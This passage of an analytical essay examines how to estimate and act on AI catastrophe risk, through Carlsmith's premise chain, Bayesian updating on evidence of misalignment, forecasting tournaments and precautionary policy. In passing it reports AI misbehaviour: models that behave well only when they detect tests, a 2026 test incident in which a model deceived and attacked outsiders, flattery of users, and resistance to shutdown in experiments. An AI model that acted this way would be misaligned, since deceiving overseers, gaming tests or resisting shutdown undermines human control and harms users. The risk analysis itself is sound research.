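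The third premise is still open. It compares how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build, so one unsafe system cannot settle it. Newer models' better test results cannot settle it either, because those models recognize tests more often. No incident has come near the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The July incident caused no real-world harm.

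### When a step comes true

If a catastrophe cannot happen without a certain step, learning that the step has happened must make the catastrophe more likely. Every future that contains W also contains S, so P(W and S) is the same as P(W), and

P(W|S) = P(W) / P(S)

Carlsmith's original figures imply a catastrophe in 51 of 1,000 possible futures, or about 5 percent. All 51 are among the 650 futures in which dangerous systems become possible to build. Someone who learns that they are possible can rule out the other 350, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 51 in 650, or 8 percent. If people also have strong incentives to build them, only 520 futures remain, and the chance is about 10 percent. Anyone who accepted his 2021 figures and thinks that events have confirmed the first two premises should therefore have roughly doubled their estimate, even if they haven't changed their mind about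 how hard it is to make AI safe.

The more surprising the step was, the larger the increase. Confirming a step that already had a 95 percent chance raises the probability of the whole scenario by only about a twentieth. A sceptic who put a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and its first step at 50 percent must double the estimate to 1 in 5,000 once that step is confirmed, which may still not worry the sceptic much.

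In practice, people who learn that a step has happened also learn when and how it happened. If dangerous systems are possible by 2027 instead of 2069, there is much more time for the remaining steps to happen before 2070. If the systems learned mainly from human writing, their goals might be easier to shape, or bad goals might only be harder to notice. Under the formula, the bare fact that a step happened always raises the probability of the whole scenario, but the other details can add to that increase or reverse it.

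### When evidence for a step lowers the total

An AI system's misbehaviour is usually evidence for only one step of the scenario. It makes it more probable that the system is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend, but it can also show which kind of misalignment the system has. Suppose someone thinks present training methods will have one of three results. The figures here are invented, and the last column counts the futures in which people see an AI model misbehave strikingly this year.

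| Result of present training methods | Out of 1,000 futures | Futures in which people see misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden misalignment that nobody catches in time, ending in catastrophe | 100 | 20 |
| Clumsy misalignment that people catch and correct | 300 | 270 |
| No misalignment | 600 | 60 |

The visible misbehaviour is 20 percent likely if the model's misalignment is hidden, 90 percent likely if it is clumsy, and 10 percent likely if the model is not misaligned, since a sound model can still have a bug. Before anyone sees any evidence, the chance of misalignment is 40 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent.

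A model misbehaves in 350 of the 1,000 futures. Observing this raises the chance of misalignment to 83 percent, because 290 of the 350 involve misalignment. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.7 percent, because only 20 of them end in catastrophe. The observation is therefore strong evidence for a step that the catastrophe requires, but evidence against the catastrophe itself. If no model had misbehaved, the chance of misalignment would have dropped to 17 percent, while the chance of catastrophe would have risen slightly, to 12 percent.

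The result depends on how often the hidden kind produces visible misbehaviour. If it did so in 70 percent of the catastrophic futures instead of 20 percent, 70 of the 400 futures with misbehaviour would end in catastrophe, and the risk would rise to 17.5 percent. At about 37 percent, seeing misbehaviour would not change the risk, because misbehaviour is equally common in the futures that do not end in catastrophe (330 out of 900). A report of misbehaviour should raise the estimated risk of catastrophe only if such a report was more likely in the catastrophic futures than in the others.

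Real observations can be sorted by whether they suggest clumsy or hidden misalignment. A chatbot that openly insults its users fits the clumsy kind. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is more worrying, because a hidden fault would probably look like that. The July 2026 incident is harder to classify because Mythos 5 was deceptive but attacked in a public place and left accounts behind. A system patient enough to wait for a chance to take over would probably have done neither.

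The figures also depend on how people respond, because a visible failure can lead them to fix the problem. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35 percent chance of being false partly because he expected a good number of such warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. He does not find this very comforting. In his talk, he said that people working to prevent the next large pandemic had been disappointed by governments' response to COVID-19, and that he expected people to see the danger from AI quite clearly and continue anyway. If he is right, the clumsy kind of misalignment would be less likely to be corrected, and the table makes visible misbehaviour look too reassuring.

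### Why support does not always pass along a chain

In philosophers' terms, the problem is that evidential support is not transitive. A can support B, and B can support C, without A supporting C. Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, gives an example with playing cards. Learning that a card is a heart makes it certain to be red, and learning that a card is red raises the chance that it is a diamond from a quarter to a half, but a heart cannot be a diamond. Likewise, the misbehaviour in the AI example shows that there is misalignment, but of a kind that seldom ends in catastrophe.

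Support does carry over if a reliable friend looks at the card and says only that it is red. The friend's statement bears on whether the card is a diamond only through its colour. Roche describes a proof by Tomoji Shogenji that support always carries over in such cases. Let E be the evidence, M the step it supports (here misalignment) and W the whole scenario. Shogenji's condition is that once someone knows whether M is true, E makes no further difference to W:

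P(W|M and E) = P(W|M)

P(W|not M and E) = P(W|not M)

Philosophers say that M then "screens off" E from W. In that case the change in the probability of the whole is

P(W|E) − P(W) = [P(W|M) − P(W|not M)] × [P(M|E) − P(M)]

The first bracket is positive if the step makes the whole scenario more likely, and the second is positive if the evidence makes the step more likely. If both are positive, their product is positive.

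Elliott Sober has discussed the same question using fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, an intermediate form may once have existed and may have left a fossil. Finding the fossil is evidence that the form existed, and so that the species are related. Once biologists know that the form existed, whether one of its skeletons survived has no further bearing on whether the species are related. Failing to find a fossil is evidence against the form's existence and the species' relatedness, but it is very weak if skeletons rarely survive.

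Roche proved that a looser condition is enough, with "at least as large as" in place of both equals signs. The result therefore still holds if the evidence favours the whole scenario in some additional way. In the AI example, a catastrophe cannot happen without misalignment, so both sides of the second line are zero. The only thing left to check is whether, given that a system is misaligned, the way people found out about the misalignment makes a catastrophe less likely.

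In the example it does. Misalignment leads to catastrophe in 100 of 400 futures, or 25 percent, but observed misalignment leads to it in only 20 of 290, or 7 percent. Someone who ignored the difference would multiply 25 percent by the new 83 percent chance of misalignment and get a risk of 21 percent, more than three times the correct figure. Roche notes that support can carry over even when his condition fails, as the other version of the example shows. There, observed misalignment leads to catastrophe in 70 of 340 futures, or 21 percent. This is still below 25 percent, but the chance of misalignment rises enough to increase the total risk.

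So evidence from inside a system could be worth more than evidence from its behaviour. If a tool that read a model's internal activity detected 90 percent of misaligned models, whether their misalignment was hidden or clumsy, and gave a false alarm for 10 percent of sound ones, the alarm would go off in 420 of the 1,000 futures. Of those 420, 90 would be catastrophic, so an alarm would raise the risk to 21 percent if nobody acted on it. Nobody has a tool that reliable, and it might be hardest to build for the models that hide their goals best.

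### Mistakes in multiplying

People who are alarmed by a striking observation often forget the steps that nobody has observed. The survival of an unwanted trait through safety training in a model organism, for instance, is not evidence that companies will deploy a model with that trait, or that people will then fail to regain control. Even if Carlsmith's first four premises had all come true, including the trillion dollars of damage, a catastrophe would still be less likely than not by his figures.

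Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. Trump won, though one surprising result does not prove that the method was bad. To judge the later stages, Silver needed to imagine what he would believe about Trump after seeing him win the earlier ones. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), suspected that Silver had kept using his original opinion.

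This kind of mistake can be very large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance in a careless world and a 30 percent chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which world it is should give any single step 60 percent. Multiplying 60 percent by itself six times gives less than 5 percent, but the true figure is

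½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27

The simple product is too low because the steps are correlated. By the time five steps have happened, the world is almost certainly careless, and the sixth step has about a 90 percent chance of happening. Correlation can also make a later step less likely, for example if a disaster at the fourth step frightens governments into acting before the fifth.

The number of steps also affects the result. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90 percent likely. At that limit, six steps give at most 53 percent, and twenty give at most 12 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a person who refuses to use very high probabilities can make anything look nearly impossible by adding steps. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument with three premises, which he rated at 65, 35 and 20 percent. The answer was again about 5 percent,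 though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also observed that using few premises can mislead, because one premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere is uneasy about the social pressure he feels to simply accept Nate Soares's argument that Carlsmith's method is biased. When a list of steps produces a low estimate, Sempere would give some weight both to the explanation that the method is biased and to the explanation that the event requires many things to go wrong. For instance, an AI disaster that kills many people and one that kills everyone seem to him to be separate steps that need separate estimates.

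He is more suspicious of chains built on vague concepts. His example is the argument that a tax on the value of land does no economic damage, because nobody can respond to the tax by making less land. The reasoning looks sound, but officials have to estimate what the land would be worth without its buildings, and the tax may do damage through those estimates. Arguments that use "power-seeking" and "misaligned" may have similar hidden gaps, in which case a person could accept every premise and still be wrong about the conclusion.

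A chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. Carlsmith says his total is a lower bound even for disasters caused by power-seeking AI. A company might release a dangerous system that did not look attractive, or someone might build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power or cause a disaster, and misaligned systems that do fatal damage without seeking power. A commenter on the draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI warned that defining the danger narrowly can make the estimate look lower and give readers a false sense of security.

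The risks from independent routes add up like those from repeated critical tries. With routes of 5, 3 and 2 percent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is a little under 10 percent. Pessimists can misuse this calculation, just as optimists can misuse a long chain. Someone reluctant to give any imaginable route less than 3 percent could list twenty and get a total of 46 percent. Each route is itself a chain of unproved steps, and many routes share some of those steps. If AI never becomes capable enough to overpower people, for example, every route that depends on that capability fails at once.

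## Expert judgement and forecasts of events that have never occurred

Carlsmith's six probabilities were one person's judgment, and he admitted that his total changed with his mood. Asking many people, including some who have forecast well before, and paying them for accuracy can produce a steadier estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried this between June and October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions that were settled within a year or two, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general.

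### The 2022 tournament

Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. Hadshar and the institute report the participants' median answers about AI.

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12 percent | 2.13 percent |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |

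These medians hide a wide spread. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ran from 0.25 percent to 12 percent.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people mostly look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But even without this bias, someone who thinks the danger begins with superintelligence should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

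The sample was also skewed. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

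When FRI asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. When the same readers discussed this result, an FRI employee replied that the wording probably mattered less to people who already had a view or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect on the public would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

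### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

FRI could not pay participants in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions that came due after 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, recommended this method. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts. Someone who privately thought the chance of extinction was 10 percent could have scored very well by predicting 3 percent for the experts and 0.4 percent for the superforecasters.

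Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will conclude, so it rewards the search for truth only indirectly. It assumes that careful work brings people closer to the truth, and that doing this work is the best way to predict others' conclusions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But they doubt that either assumption holds for AI, where forecasters have little evidence to find. Forecasters in a second tournament can also look up the medians from the first to predict each other's answers, instead of doing the work.

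The participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the danger. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). This does not show that the lower figures are more accurate. Hadshar explains that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

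### What would change their minds

Some critics thought the two sides had not argued for long enough. In April and May 2023, FRI therefore brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

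The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. The table gives the median answers for some of these events.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance it happens | Worried: risk of catastrophe if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
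| AI kills large numbers of people in two incidents, and more in the later one | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
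| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5 percent or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

These figures are rough because each side had only 11 people. The worried group's median estimate of the risk rose to 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on one version of the question about AI killing people, but it was 17 percent when they spent about an hour on another version.

Evidence short of a catastrophe could persuade the sceptics. They distrusted long theoretical arguments, but they would multiply their estimate by ten if testers found the abilities in the first row. The worried group half expected that finding, so they would hardly react to it, though they would be slightly reassured if it had not been made by 2030. A theoretical solution to alignment would greatly reassure them but would not change the sceptics' estimate. Each group would also give more weight to a change of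 mind among its own experts than among the other group's.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the best of these questions for bringing the sides together, the one about copying and shutdown, should close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and C is the event, then

P(X) ≥ P(C) × P(X|C)

A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent cannot give more than a 10 percent chance to an event that would raise that estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Consistency therefore requires people with very low estimates to think it unlikely that they will ever see reason to raise them much, so this expectation is not a sign of stubbornness.

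The groups agreed on several points despite their different headline figures. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances (40 percent and 30 percent) that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

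### Looking for comparable cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

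A good enough theory can replace past cases. Physics, for example, can be used to estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth. There is no such theory for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters are guessing. They point out that the participants' written reasons contained the kind of speculation anyone might produce, such as that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

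In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find reference classes anyway. These are his weighted averages for the chance of extinction in the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives.

| Reference class | What he counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that died out, such as large mammals after humans arrived | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Inventions that caused human extinction (none) | 3.9% |
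| Consumer products | Cars, drugs and meat with serious defects | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other suspected causes of extinction | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and so on | 0.005% |

His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He calls the exercise rough and intends the results only as a starting point.

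The row on inventions shows how much the choices matter. Since no invention has ended humanity, the estimate has to come partly from a prior. Under the one he chose, n harmless inventions leave the next one with a chance of

0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting 81 inventions separately gives 0.6 percent, while grouping the same inventions into seven broad categories gives about 6 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right that a range that wide cannot settle the argument. But the exercise is more useful than they allow, because it shows what each side has to assume. Estimates near the top of the range rely on the comparison with animals, so people who give them can be asked why an AI that people train and sell should resemble a species that evolved to compete with others. Anyone who gives an estimate near the bottom has to explain why a machine that can plan should be compared with asteroids, which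 cannot.

### Forecasters who exaggerate small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record cannot make up for a forecast's lack of justification, because the record would not show whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1 percent. G therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 percent chance, which is 10,000 times too high.

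Under the logarithmic score, forecasters receive the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. G goes wrong on only a fraction ε of the events, and loses an average of roughly ε on each of those, so over all events F's average lead is around

ε × ε = 0.0001

Luck also affects the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance for a single forecast at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). Reducing that to 0.00003, well below F's lead, takes about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, F's lead is about ε³, or one in a million, so N has to be about a trillion.

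Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation is right for the case they describe, but the number of questions needed is so large mainly because forecasters F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on 99 percent of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, only about 1,000 of them about rare events. A direct check is easier still. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three that is good evidence that 1 percent was too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

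A forecaster who passed this check by being accurate about rare earthquakes and coups could still be badly wrong about superintelligence. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe an election expert who announced that aliens were about to land. Their case therefore rests mainly on their argument about reference classes, and the hundred million forecasts add little to it.

They also think the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration, but a figure towards the top of a forecaster's range can be correct. Forecasters who give zero to something that then happens lose infinitely many points, so those who are unsure have reason to choose a higher figure. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million, the chance of the event is the average of the two, about 0.5 percent. Doubts about a safety argument should raise a very low calculated risk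 for the same reason.

### The case for giving numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and later joined the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much. She also thinks that changes in a forecast can be more informative than its level. In the ten weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade, while the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34 to 70 percent.

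The Ukraine example is weaker support than it looks, because the question was settled within weeks and could be compared with many earlier invasions. Her point about clear reasoning is better, and one of her examples illustrates it. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because by the inequality above, the sceptic's current estimate must be at least 1 percent of one in a thousand, or 1 in 100,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

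### What people can score

Forecasts about AI progress can be checked every year, and most have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

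Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

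Some forecasters instead expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the speed in their own scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

These misses share a cause, so they offer fewer separate lessons than they seem to. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, so forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all failed. Still, anyone now forecasting AI capabilities should allow for past forecasts having been too low. The low forecasts do not seem to come from a general lack of skill. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI forecasters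 now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance to AI solving a Millennium problem that year.

The record also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They warned that forecasters have many reasons to exaggerate AI's effects on the world, and said that if people trust anyone's figures, they should trust superforecasters' over AI experts'. On the questions that can be checked, superforecasters were no more accurate than experts overall, and on AI they were less accurate and erred toward underestimating its effects.

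The scored forecasts bear on whether very powerful AI will arrive by 2100, not on how likely a catastrophe is once it does, so the experts could still be wrong about extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought its arrival about 90 percent likely, and raising that to 100 would move their risk estimate only from 0.12 percent to about 0.13. An early arrival matters more, because it leaves more years for something to go wrong and fewer to prepare. After the tournament, FRI asked participants for the risk of extinction by 2100 if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for the same people's unconditional forecasts in the tournament. For the AI experts who answered, the figures were 6 percent and 2 percent. So even if both groups accepted that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median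 would still be six times the superforecasters'.

The remaining disagreement is about how such machines would behave and whether people could stop them, and a good record of forecasting benchmarks is little guide to that. Kokotajlo's forecasts of the pace of AI were unusually accurate, but this does not test his estimate of an 80 or 90 percent chance of failure. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their long-range estimates of risk were all close to zero. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and they may show whether accuracy over eight years is any more informative.

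Waiting until 2100 would hardly help to settle which group's forecast was better. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 99.62 percent chance that AI will not have caused extinction by then, and the experts' implies a 97 percent chance. If it has not, the Bayes factor in favour of the superforecasters would be only 1.03.

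## How much indirect evidence is enough to act on

The engineers who found seepage under their dam had good reason to stop filling the reservoir at a 17 percent chance of a defect, even though the dam was probably sound. A pause would do little harm, and a burst could drown a town. If the town were running out of drinking water, a 17 percent chance might not be enough reason to stop. Whether evidence of a danger is enough to act on depends on how likely it makes the disaster, and also on how much harm the disaster and the precaution would do. Superforecasters and AI experts, whose median estimates of extinction from AI differ by a factor of about eight, could therefore support the same precaution if it would do little harm. Two people with identical estimates could disagree about a precaution that would do more.

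### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make this kind of decision about AI while the evidence is still incomplete. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that do not work or do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to the danger.

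The dilemma is worse for dangers that may come from future AI systems than for those already present. Bengio and colleagues found solid evidence that criminals use AI for fraud and hacking, but for future dangers they had to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. In February 2026 they concluded, using only evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control. Five months later, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test. That attack was far from a loss of control, but it shows how quickly such an assessment can go out of date.

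Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policies. Some of the same researchers helped write a companion research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which sets out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI before it happens. It proposes measuring the abilities a system would need to escape control, such as evading oversight, persuading people, hacking, and acquiring money and computing power, as well as its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses those abilities. Researchers have already run experiments on whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers or resist being shut down.

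This resembles the nuclear industry's use of precursors, except that nobody can calculate how likely the rest of the accident would be. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that such experiments provide evidence only about single components of a takeover, and that assessing the whole risk still relies more on prediction than on empirical science. They also point out that the worst behaviour testers find in a model is only a lower limit on the worst it could do, so tests tend to underestimate the danger. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how excessively its GPT-4o model flattered users, and the model went on to affirm some people's unhealthy behaviour.

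Sometimes a warning exists before anyone looks for it. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of an online forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem.

### Arguments for acting on less

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the right standard of proof depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing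 evidence.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on the claim that evidence will not simply accumulate if governments wait, because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise engineers not to write down the dangers they notice, in case the documents come up in court. Casper and colleagues therefore propose 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, prompt reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They say that a registration rule that covers the wrong company would only create some unnecessary paperwork.

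They also warn that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The warning is fair, but the danger was real in all their examples (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change). A balanced test would also include scares that came to nothing, in which the people asking for more evidence were right.

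In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. He then asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised the state to consider modelling, simulation and historical cases as well as harms already observed. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The evidence on AI is weaker than the evidence on nuclear weapons because it has no tested theory behind it, but the general advice is sound. Later that year California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both requirements are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense.

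In *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) argue more radically that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a possible loss is total and permanent, which they call ruin. A gambler who keeps staking everything will eventually lose it, however good the odds on each bet. Similarly, a civilization that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin every year has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Taleb and his colleagues would therefore require anyone proposing an activity that risks global ruin to prove that it is safe. They exempt activities whose dangers stay local, and they count nuclear power among these.

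Their arithmetic is a good reason to be strict about risks that people take repeatedly. It is less helpful when every option carries some risk of ruin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If he is right that this would be disastrous, a rule against risking ruin forbids both halting and continuing, so people still have to compare probabilities.

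### Arguments for asking for more

Burdensome restrictions need reasons that the people they affect can examine. A government that closes a company or bans a line of research based on one expert's intuition cannot explain its decision to someone with a different intuition. This is part of why Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on forecasts of extinction. Martin Casado of a16z, quoted by Casper and colleagues, wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand how much danger AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

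Delaying AI as a precaution can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so many people would die because of an unnecessary delay. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he suggested accepting 9 percent annual economic growth instead of 10 in exchange for insurance against AI's risks. Even a one-point difference would leave the economy about 17 percent smaller after twenty years.

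False alarms also make people less likely to listen to the next warning. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey, and American officials, fearing an epidemic like that of 1918, vaccinated more than 40 million people. No epidemic came, the vaccine seems to have caused a paralysing illness in about one recipient in 100,000, and newspapers were soon calling the programme a fiasco. It may have been a reasonable gamble given what officials knew that spring, but people judge a warning by what happens afterwards.

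The two camps are closer than they sound in their slogans. In the best-known call for evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. One of the sixteen, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the California group. Casper and colleagues agree that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules. The two camps still disagree about whether to take expensive measures now or wait for clearer signs of danger.

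### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe is coming. It would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 2 units would prevent it. Acting now costs 2 units whether or not the catastrophe is coming. Never acting costs 5 units on average, so acting now is better than never acting.

People can also wait and take the precaution only if they see a warning. Let r be the chance that, if the catastrophe is coming, a usable warning comes first. "Usable" means that it arrives in time, people recognize it and they act on it. They then pay 2, and otherwise they lose 100. The average cost of waiting is

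0.05 × [2r + 100(1 − r)] = 5 − 4.9r

This is less than 2 only if r is greater than 3/4.9, or about 0.61. Waiting is therefore reasonable only for someone who is fairly confident of a usable warning.

That level of confidence is harder to justify than it looks, because a warning has to come in time and people have to act on it. If the chance of a timely warning is 80 percent, and the chance that people act on one is 70 percent, r is only 0.56.

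The same calculation with other starting probabilities gives these results.

| Chance of catastrophe | Average cost of never acting | Waiting is better than acting now if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 | Waiting is always better |
| 2 percent | 2 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 0.92 |

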